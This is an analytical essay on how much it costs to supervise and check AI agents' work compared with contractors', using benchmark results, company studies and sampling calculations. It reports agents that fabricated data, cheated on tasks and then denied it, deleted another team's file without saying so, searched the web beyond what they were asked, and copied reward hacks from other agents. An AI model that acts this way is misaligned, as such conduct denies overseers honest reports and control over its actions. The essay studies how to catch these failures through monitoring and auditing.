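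Agents also made time harder to record, because a programmer may work on something else while an agent runs. Suppose three agents run side by side for 40 minutes, and each needs ten minutes of the programmer's attention. A programmer who logs each task from start to finish records 120 minutes, although only 40 have passed and supervision took 30. The early trial could treat time on a task as effort. A study of current agents has to record attention separately, or it will overstate the time spent supervising when someone runs several agents at once.

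### Whether code that passes its tests is fit to use

If passing automatic tests meant that code was ready to use, checking it would cost almost nothing. METR examined this in two studies.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the programmer trial. It passed the tests on 38% of its runs. METR's researchers read 15 of its solutions, one per task, and found none ready for the project to accept. All four that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had faulty documentation or formatting.

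The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a solution up to standard. The average was 26 minutes for solutions that passed the tests, which implies about 48 for those that failed. The original programmers had taken an average of 78 minutes to do the tasks. Delegation would therefore save time only if writing the brief and reading the result took less than about 36 minutes. The repair times are rough guesses by people who did not write the original code. They also assume that a person does the repair, though a principal could first tell the agent that it forgot the documentation and let it try again.

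In the second study, METR (2026) had four maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, review 296 AI-written changes. Most of these had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from past problems in real projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. Nobody told them which were which, though they may have recognised some.

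The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which had already gone into the software, so an acceptance rate depends on the reviewer as well as the work. After allowing for this, METR found that about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures rely on a shaky extrapolation, but the gap between them is large.

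OpenAI has warned that tests written for one particular change may also be too strict and fail a different but valid solution. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it examined, which suggests that false passes are the larger concern, at least in this benchmark. All the models in both studies are more than a year old, and newer models' work probably needs less repair. The percentages are likely to become outdated sooner than the finding that a principal has to check for more than the tests cover.

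### The missing timings for contractors

The maintainer study comes closest to directly comparing the time needed to check human and AI work, because the same reviewers judged both without being told which was which. METR also asked them to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change from scratch, but its article reports their decisions and not those times.

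The times alone would not answer the question, because the human changes were final versions that had already been through review, while each agent had a single attempt and no feedback. METR suggests a fairer design, timing both people and agents until the work is finished.

No published study appears to have timed the same reviewers on contractors' and agents' work under equal conditions. Wiles and colleagues gave managers identical documents under different labels, but everyone had the same 20 minutes. A proper test at the grinder firm would send the same 30 briefs to freelancers and to an agent, hide who wrote each draft, and log the manager's minutes on each until it was good enough to accept. The source could be hidden only while the manager checks the drafts, because questions and requests for permission would reveal it. The manager would need to log the time spent on those separately.

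Until someone does this, the measured minutes allow only an indirect comparison. People checking a contractor's answer to the aquarium question would probably also be too quick to trust a sensible method. They might make fewer mistakes if the contractor admitted that the child's price was a guess.

### Why an agent's own report cannot replace a check

An agent can write a fluent account of its work in seconds, and reading that account takes much less time than checking the work. The account helps a reviewer find their way around the work, but it has two weaknesses as evidence that the work is correct.

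An agent's report often comes from the same process as its error. If an agent miscounts the items in a basket, its summary will probably contain the same wrong number, without any dishonesty, and rereading the report won't reveal the mistake.

Second, an agent may not report what it did wrong. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

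An agent can also exaggerate its work in a report without hiding any particular act. If it looks up the prices of only three competitors out of ten and calls its comparison thorough, a manager who reads only the summary will accept work that is far from complete.

An agent's description of its work is more useful the more often it differs when the work is bad. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 market reports are wrong. If the agent describes all of them as complete and accurate, the manager learns nothing from the descriptions. If it flags half of the wrong reports and none of the good ones, 10 of the remaining 90 are wrong, or 11%. The manager can send the flagged reports back without reading them closely, but an 11% error rate is still too high to skip checking the rest.

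Records are better evidence when the agent does not write them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its authority and deceived someone. The agent did not effectively erase evidence from its logs in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them. Reading logs takes time too, as the Magentic-UI participants found. The UK AI Security Institute used another AI model to read logs, and treats the rates of cheating it found as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

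### How many pieces an auditor has to inspect

A principal who can't check everything may inspect a random sample. The sample size needed depends heavily on which model did the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to Faisal.

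Let p be the share of bad items and q the chance that the auditor recognises a bad item on seeing it. Each randomly chosen item then exposes a problem with probability pq, and the chance that n items in a row expose nothing is (1 − pq)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − pq)

rounded up to a whole number. The table applies this to four of the cheating rates, first for an auditor who recognises every case and then for one who recognises half, about the detection rate in the Magentic-UI study.

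| Model | Cheating rate | Items to inspect, all cases recognised | Items to inspect, half recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 | 748 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 | 74 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 | 8 |

When cheating is rare, halving either the cheating rate or the share of cases the auditor recognises roughly doubles the sample needed. At four minutes a check, an auditor who recognises every case would need 16 minutes to catch Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating and about 25 hours to catch GPT-6.2 Astra. The second column of sample sizes may be more realistic, because both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, as Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Efroni avoids this problem by building tasks with planted shortcuts that a program can detect.

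The more honest model's work contains far fewer bad items, so the principal loses less by missing them, and the larger sample does not make that model a worse choice. But because bad items are rare, it costs more to prove that the work is clean and to keep a paid checker alert. An auditor who inspects 20 items and finds nothing wrong has learned little. This happens 85% of the time when the cheating rate is 0.8%, but also 19% of the time when the rate is 8%. If the auditor recognises every case, a clean sample of 20 rules out only rates above about 14% with 95% confidence.

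These rates also come from Gray Swan's scenarios, and a firm's own work may give an agent occasion to misbehave more or less often. They don't include ordinary mistakes. The formula also applies to those mistakes and to a contractor's errors, so an auditor could use it to compare the agent with the contractor once the firm knows how often each goes wrong.

The calculation assumes that bad items occur independently of one another, which may be false when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

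When bad reports are clustered, which reports an auditor samples matters as much as how many. Suppose agents produce 1,000 reports in 50 batches of 20, and every report in one batch is bad. The overall rate is 2%, so the formula gives a sample of 149. An auditor who reads one report from each batch is certain to read a bad one within 50 reports, while an auditor who reads seven whole batches, or 140 reports, has only a 14% chance of picking the bad batch.

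After finding a bad report, the principal may also have to remove it from the files that other agents can read and recheck whatever they produced after seeing it, because Vaid found that most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

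## Benchmarks that price the same task done by a person and by AI

On the average task in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, an expert's work costs $361, GPT-5's work costs less than a dollar, and an expert's check of GPT-5's work costs $86. The check costs more than 100 times as much as GPT-5's work. Benchmarks like this also report how often the AI's work is good enough to use, so a principal can estimate when an agent saves money and how it compares with a contractor.

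### How GDPval compares experts with models

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or design file. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and some take weeks.

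For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked human and AI work without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. Graders could sometimes identify the AI work, since Grok's output occasionally included the model's name. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, as good as or better than the human expert's on 47.6% of tasks. Two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

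### Savings with and without a human check

The popular claim that AI does such work about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts is based only on the model's running time and the bill for it, regardless of the quality of its report. By this measure, GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. The expert took 404 minutes and cost $361, which implies that GPT-5 ran for about four and a half minutes and cost 76 cents.

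Patwardhan and colleagues therefore added the cost of a person checking the work. Their graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they saw it, which costs $86 at median wages. That time is only a rough guide to how long a principal would take, because the graders had to read at least two versions of the work but, unlike a principal, could compare the model's version with an expert's.

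The table covers two ways an expert can use the model. The expert can try it once and do the task personally if the result isn't good enough, or keep asking it for new versions until one is. The table shows how many times faster and cheaper each method is than an expert working alone. A number below one means using the model is slower or more expensive.

| Model | Share of tasks where graders preferred the model's work | No check (speed / cost) | One try (speed / cost) | Repeated tries (speed / cost) |
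|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 / 5,172 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 / 1,265 | 1.02 / 1.06 | 1.06 / 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 / 480 | 1.08 / 1.13 | 1.28 / 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 / 474 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 1.39 / 1.63 |

GPT-4o costs by far the least to run, but it is the only model that loses money once the cost of checking its work is included. Repeated tries increase the loss because each failed version needs another check.

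### The acceptance rate at which delegation pays

The calculation for a single try is a simpler form of the earlier expected-cost equation, with a check that never makes a mistake:

expected cost = model cost + review cost + share rejected × cost of doing the task oneself

For GPT-5, this is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. The expert saves $54 a task.

Delegation breaks even when the acceptance rate equals the cost of running the model and checking its work, divided by the cost of the expert doing the task. For GPT-5, that is $86.76 ÷ $361, or 24%. Below that rate, the expert would spend less by doing the task without the model. The threshold is 28% when measured in minutes instead of dollars.

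The same threshold applies to each further attempt, which is worth its cost only if it has more than a 24% chance of succeeding. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the chance stays the same on every try, but consider this too harsh on the model because an expert would improve the instructions and check faster the second time. If the second check cost half as much, a 12% chance would be enough. In the earlier METR example, a plain repeat had a one in six chance of succeeding, which would justify this quicker check but not a full one.

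The calculation also defines acceptable work strictly, counting only results that graders preferred to the expert's. A manager would often accept something slightly worse. When other experts reviewed the cases GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human version, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". At that rate, even if GPT-5 lost every comparison it didn't win, only about 18% of its results would be unfit for use. A principal who rejected only those would spend about $151 a task, less than half the cost of doing the work.

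That lower standard makes rare disasters more important. The reviewers rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or at most 2% of all its results, as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If each catastrophic result did $10,000 of damage and the check missed half of them (both figures are assumptions), the expected damage would be about $90 a task, more than the $54 saved by a single try. The researchers left out the cost of such mistakes and assumed that the human expert's work was always usable.

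### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's cost estimates cover only models from 2024 and 2025. Newer acceptance rates are available for the harder jobs in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The freelancers reported an average fee of $632.60 and an average of 28.9 hours of work per project, or about $22 an hour. Half of the projects cost $200 or less.

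An agent receives the brief and the client's files and delivers a finished product. Evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of products that pass, which is close to what a principal would call an acceptance rate.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's published comparisons, in which Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, while Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

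Some of the rise in the acceptance rate up to July came from giving agents more resources, which also raised running costs. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI also criticised successive drafts until it approved one or the money ran out.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators judged each project and agreed 94.4% of the time. But agreement this high is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Evaluators will probably disagree more often as agents improve and produce more borderline work.

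The length of a project doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will succeed at it. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and got worse as tasks grew longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with length. The Center for AI Safety notes that models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, but can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours.

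### Trying an agent before hiring a contractor

Patwardhan and colleagues left out the time it takes to check a person's work. That favours the human, because a principal has to check a contractor's report too. The following calculation adds this check and uses the Remote Labor Index projects to compare hiring a contractor straight away with trying an agent first and hiring the contractor only if the agent's work fails.

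| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's fee | $632.60 | Published average |
| Agent's acceptance rate | 8.3% to 41.3% | Published scores, assumed to apply equally to cheap and expensive projects |
| Running cost, Fable models | $150 | Published limit for Fable 5, assumed to be fully spent and to apply to Fable 5.2 |
| Running cost, other models | $50 | Published limit for Opus 4.8, assumed to be fully spent and to apply to newer models |
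| Checking one delivery, from either | $86 | Assumed, borrowed from GDPval |
| Contractor's acceptance rate | 100% | Assumed |

Hiring the contractor costs $719, including the check. Trying an agent first costs the running cost, plus $86, plus the share rejected times $719.

| Agent tried first | Acceptance rate | Expected cost | Compared with hiring the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (July) | 8.3% | $795 | $76 more |
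| Fable 5 (July) | 15.8% | $841 | $122 more |
| GPT-6 Astra (November) | 20.8% | $705 | $13 less |
| Opus 5.5 (November) | 21.3% | $702 | $17 less |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | 41.3% | $658 | $61 less |

The break-even acceptance rate is 19% for an agent that costs $50 to run and 33% for one that costs $150. On these assumptions, trying an agent first lost money in July and saved a little by November. Fable 5 had nearly twice the acceptance rate of Opus 4.8, but trying it first lost more money because it cost $100 more to run.

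The $150 may be too high for Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes a task on a different set of tests. At that price the saving would triple, to $184. The model is expensive to run mainly because it writes almost four times as much as the median competing system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price per unit of text than for the previous version, but that doesn't guarantee a lower cost per task.

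#### How the result depends on checking time

The assumed cost of checking affects the result even more. GDPval's graders took about 27% as long to check a task as the expert took to do it. At that rate, checking a 28.9-hour freelance project would take almost eight hours and cost about $369 at the graders' average wage. The break-even rate would then be 42% for an agent that costs $50 to run and 52% for one that costs $150, and every agent in the table would lose money.

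On the other hand, a principal may be able to reject bad work quickly. Scale Labs analysed failures from earlier agents and found that about 36% were incomplete, with missing files or truncated videos, and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt files. A principal can notice missing files without spending the 109 minutes a full check takes. If rejecting bad work cost only $20 and accepting good work still required the full $86 check, the break-even rate for the agent that costs $50 to run would drop from 19% to 11%.

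Poor work gets harder to reject quickly as agents learn to produce work that looks finished. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A client could discover this only by opening the model. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring also looked much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were unprofessional.

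An automated reviewer also accepted flawed work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files in real applications, and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on older models' work matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted far too much of newer models' work, including 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, when people accepted 8.3%. Even if it accepted every good project, more than half of the work it passed was unacceptable to people. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a principal choose an agent, but not decide whether to pay for a particular piece of work.

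#### Cheap contractors and free repairs

An agent can save less money when contractors charge less. For a project with the median fee of $200, hiring a contractor and checking the work costs $286. With the original $86 check, an agent that costs $50 to run would need an acceptance rate of 48% to break even, and one that costs $150 would need 83%. A small project would probably need less computing and a shorter check, which would lower both break-even rates.

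The assumption that contractors always deliver acceptable work comes from the benchmark, whose researchers chose successful human projects as the standard. But in METR's review of software changes, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written ones that had already been merged. If we instead assume that a fifth of contractors' deliveries need a free repair and a second full check, each contractor project would cost about $17 more. This would improve the agent's relative cost a little, but much less than a faster check would.

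Contractors' fees may also change as clients use more AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related freelance projects. Both companies have a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers. Larger budgets would make replacing the contractor more attractive, unless the projects grew because clients gave AI the easy parts and hired people for the rest.

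### The faults behind a low price

For small jobs, the price difference between a freelancer and an agent can be less than the cost of half an hour of a manager's time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared freelancers with four agents on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired 48 freelancers through Upwork, three for each task, and recorded what both groups did on their computers.

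The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. An agent called OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that people and agents both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time.

The larger of the two price gaps is $23.85, which pays for about 24 minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour. If supervising the agent takes that much longer than supervising the freelancer, the saving is gone. The agents' success rates were also 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', so the manager would spend some of that time on repairs.

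Some faults would be harder to find than others. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another struggled to extract numbers from company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other copies without being asked. Agents also misread instructions, made calculation errors and failed to convert files into the format the user wanted.

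Someone who glances at the spreadsheet of invented bills will see nothing wrong. The only reliable check is to compare every amount with the scans, which takes nearly as long as typing the amounts in.

To find where an agent went wrong, the researchers broke its recorded activity into steps with plain descriptions. This often failed because the agent rarely mentioned what it had changed. One step was described as writing a program to extract data from five receipts, but the program contained five invented entries.

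The brief for an agent would also need more detail in some cases. Two thirds of the freelancers who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, although the instructions didn't ask for this. All the agents made pages for laptops only. Someone who uses an agent has to think of such requirements in advance or catch the omission afterwards.

Wang and colleagues also found that freelancers who used AI for whole tasks were 17.7% slower than those who worked without it, partly because they had to check and fix its output. Those who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster. But freelancers used AI in only about a quarter of the recorded sessions, and for whole tasks in only a quarter of those. The slowdown figure therefore comes from about three of 48 sessions, and the freelancers in them may have been less skilled to begin with.

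Dividing a task between a person and an agent can reduce both failures and delays. In one data-analysis task, an agent got stuck looking for the right files. When a person found the files first, the agent completed the analysis, and together they took 68.7% less time than the person working alone. One example can't establish how often this works, but it suggests that a principal may save more by doing the step that stopped the agent than by rejecting the result and doing the whole task.

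### The hidden cost of a complete brief

The benchmarks start with instructions that most principals would have to spend time writing. Each GDPval task went through an average of five human reviews, and experts revised the request between reviews. For the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who had completed the project supplied the brief, and the researchers followed up about anything unclear or missing, so they had already asked some of the questions that an agent or a new contractor would otherwise have needed to ask.

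Using GPT-5 saves $54 a task in the single-try example, which is about the cost of an hour of the expert's time, so an extra hour spent writing the brief would erase the saving. The whole cost of the brief counts when the alternative to an agent is doing the job personally. Because a contractor needs instructions too, only the difference in cost between the two briefs counts when choosing between an agent and a contractor.

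To test the effect of less guidance, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. The researchers didn't give the short requests to human experts, so the test can't show whether contractors would have coped better.

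GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on a lot of unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require interaction with a client. These are the jobs where a contractor's questions would be most useful and monitoring would take the most time. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems that score higher to be more useful, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could replace a whole profession.

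Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. A report can meet 65% of its criteria and still be unusable, so this average should not be used as an acceptance rate.

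A single attempt at a task also can't show how costs change when the same principal and delegate work together repeatedly. One part of GDPval suggests what a principal might gain from working with an agent repeatedly. The researchers gave GPT-5 general instructions to convert its documents into images, look for formatting errors and fix them before submitting. With these instructions, the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of tasks on which experts preferred its work rose by five percentage points.

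At GDPval's prices, getting five more acceptable results per 100 tasks saves about $18 a task. If an expert spent eight hours (an assumed figure) writing and testing such instructions, the savings would cover the cost of that time after about 24 tasks. That would take under six months for a firm that orders a market report every week, and about 24 years for a firm that orders one a year.

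## Records from organisations that use AI agents

By August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even if the employees had supervised all day, they could have spent at most ten minutes on each hour of agent work. Company records like this cover real work on a scale no experiment can match, but few companies log the time people spend directing and checking agents. Most log what their software can count, such as how long an agent ran, how often it stopped and whether anyone later deleted its code. Most published figures also come from companies that sell agents.

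### Six agent hours for every employee hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's own workforce using employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. It compares agents' hours with employees' hours, assuming a 40-hour week for each employee, and counts only interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs. According to a Korean summary, Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), when an agent splits its work among helper agents, the study adds the helpers' hours together.

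At six agent hours to each employee hour, each employee's agents work 240 hours a week on average. A week has only 168 hours, so several agents must often run at once. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, which leaves at most about three minutes of an employee's attention for each agent hour.

These ceilings don't prove that agents need less supervision than people. A manager who spends four hours a week supervising a full-time freelancer spends six minutes on each hour of work. An agent hour is also an odd unit, because ten helper agents that search the same files for six minutes each add up to one hour, and a person might need a day or a moment to find the same information.

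Anthropic sells these agents. Outside researchers questioned the motives for the study because the company was expected to list its shares soon, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. Nobody outside the company can reproduce the results, because Anthropic released no raw data. Its staff are also unusual because they chose to work at an AI company, and one described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 other companies, but all of them use Claude.

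### Why waiting time is not supervision time

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. That is four minutes of waiting for every minute of work, but it includes time when the person is in a meeting, at lunch or busy with another agent. Counting all of it as supervision would overstate the supervision, as it did for the programmer who ran three agents side by side.

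Anthropic's own figures rule out the simple reading. If the six agent hours per employee hour are all running time, and running time is a fifth of the total, sessions spent up to 24 hours waiting for every hour an employee worked. Helper agents running at the same time lower that figure, but sessions would need an average of 24 agents running at once to reduce the waiting to one hour.

The share of time an agent spends waiting can also rise when supervision stays the same. If an agent works for 20 minutes and then waits 80 minutes for its user, it waits 80% of the time. If a new model does the same work in 10 minutes and the user still takes 80, the share rises to 89%.

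An idle agent costs almost nothing, so a principal may be willing to let it wait. A freelancer who waits two days for an answer may charge for the time or take another client's job. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It matters when a deadline is near. If the coffee-grinder firm's market report is finished on Monday but waits until Thursday for one permission, it is three days late, even if giving the permission takes ten seconds.

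Agents' requests for attention take time to handle because someone has to work out which ones are urgent. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as a child with a bleeding finger. The engineer has to open each request to tell which kind it is. Some employees have built another agent to sort the requests. This can reduce interruptions, but an emergency may go unnoticed if the agent misjudges it.

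### Why nobody reads everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They counted the tokens (small pieces of text) in the agents' output and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
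| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The engineering figure corresponds to about 6.4 million words per person per week, which is more than anyone could read. This output includes plans, drafts the agent later replaces, commands, and comments on its own progress. A principal doesn't need to read it all, mainly just the finished work and the evidence for its most important claims. Software can test much of the code, and the principal can read a sample of the rest.

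A contractor also produces plenty of intermediate work, but most of it stays in their notes or their head. If a client had to read a freelancer's every discarded draft and search, the estimated reading time for human work would also be very long. An agent's intermediate work, however, is on record, so a principal can go back to it when something looks wrong.

Even for the parts that need checking, reading time is a poor estimate, because checking can take far longer than reading. A ten-page market report with 400 words a page takes 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The grinder firm's manager spent 45 minutes reading the freelancer's report and another 45 minutes on the sources and the spreadsheet. If an agent had written 40,000 words while producing its ten pages, the estimated reading time would be 160 minutes. That is closer than 16 minutes to the time a supervisor really needs,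 but only by coincidence, because it includes many words nobody should read and leaves out all the checking.

### Managing agents as work of its own

Anthropic's employees increasingly use agents to manage other agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that meta-work rose from about 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%.

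Bot Mutiny's account presents this as 22% of employees' time, which the data can't support because they measure a share of sessions, and a session may take a minute or a day. An automated classifier judged whether each of 2,000 chats was meta-work from a one-line summary. It counted writing reusable instructions, planning or reviewing for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting how to work with them.

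Meta-work also differs from supervision. An engineer who tells an agent to fix a bug, answers its questions and reads the result has spent the whole session supervising, but the classifier would count it as ordinary work. Much meta-work, meanwhile, should reduce the time needed for later supervision. If an engineer spends ten hours building an agent that checks other agents' code, and it saves 15 minutes per task, the engineer recovers those ten hours after 40 tasks. A rising share of meta-work could therefore mean that supervision is taking more of employees' time, or that they are finding ways to reduce it.

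According to calendar records, the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who manage nobody spent 16% more. The company tripled in size over that year, and growth tends to create meetings whether or not a company uses agents. Faster execution may also leave people with more decisions to make together, and logs of agent sessions would not include the time spent making them.

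### Whether agent code lasts as long as human code

A principal who spends less time checking work may have to do more repairs later. To test for this, Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by agents with code written by hand. They compared only code that the same person had added to the same folder in the same month, so that differences in how careful programmers were would not skew the results.

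They then counted how much of the agents' code and how much of the human code programmers deleted within 90 days, how much programmers deleted while fixing bugs, and how often programmers explicitly reverted (undid) a change. They also looked for signs of unfinished work, such as notes to fix something later. The two kinds of code did not differ significantly in how much was deleted or reverted.

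This finding is encouraging, and it is better evidence than a count of code written. But the comparison starts when code enters the company's software. By then an employee may have rejected three earlier versions, rewritten the brief and corrected the result. The comparison therefore covers the combined work of agents and their supervisors, and can't show how much supervision was needed. Employees also choose what to delegate. If they keep the hardest changes for themselves, agents could match them on deletions even if they would do worse on the same work.

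Even if the percentage of code that is later deleted stays the same, the number of deleted lines grows as a team adds more code. Engineers now add code about five times as often as in December 2025. Suppose a team used to add 1,000 lines a week and later deleted 2% of them. It had 20 lines to find and replace. If it now adds 5,000 lines a week, it has 100. Someone also has to notice a fault before the team can delete the faulty code, and a team with five times as much code has less time to look at each line.

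Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, following each person over time. The adopters' output rose sharply. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes two of the study's cautions, that more code is not necessarily better code and that adoption is not random. Engineers may have started using agents just when they had a lot of routine code to write. The comparison group was also made up of Anthropic engineers, who know the company's software, whereas contractors would have to learn it.

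### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's steps but interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

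Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. New users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next action. Experienced users let the agent continue and interrupt when they see a problem.

Users make far fewer small decisions if they interrupt an agent when needed instead of approving each action. In Claude Code, one instruction sets off about ten actions on average. Over 100 turns, a user who approves every action makes about 1,000 decisions, while one who interrupts in 9% of turns makes nine. But users have to be watching to interrupt, and the logs don't record whether they were following closely or happened to look up. Monitoring could therefore take less time than approving each action, or nearly as much.

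The experienced users are also a self-selected group. People who distrusted the agent may have given up before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have been willing to let it run from the start. In that case the average would rise even if nobody changed their habits. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

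#### What agents ask and why people interrupt

On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, whereas clients of offshore contractors worried that the contractors would guess instead of asking. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The table lists the most common reasons Claude Code stopped and the most common reasons people interrupted it, based on 500,000 examples of each.

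| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
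| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly half of the agent's stops were to ask the user to choose between approaches or clarify a request. These stops count as monitoring in the accounts used here, but a fuller brief could have prevented some of them. In almost a third of human interruptions, the user told the agent something it didn't know or had got wrong. This is consistent with the German bank, where managers spent most of their extra effort dealing with missing knowledge and little of it dealing with laziness.

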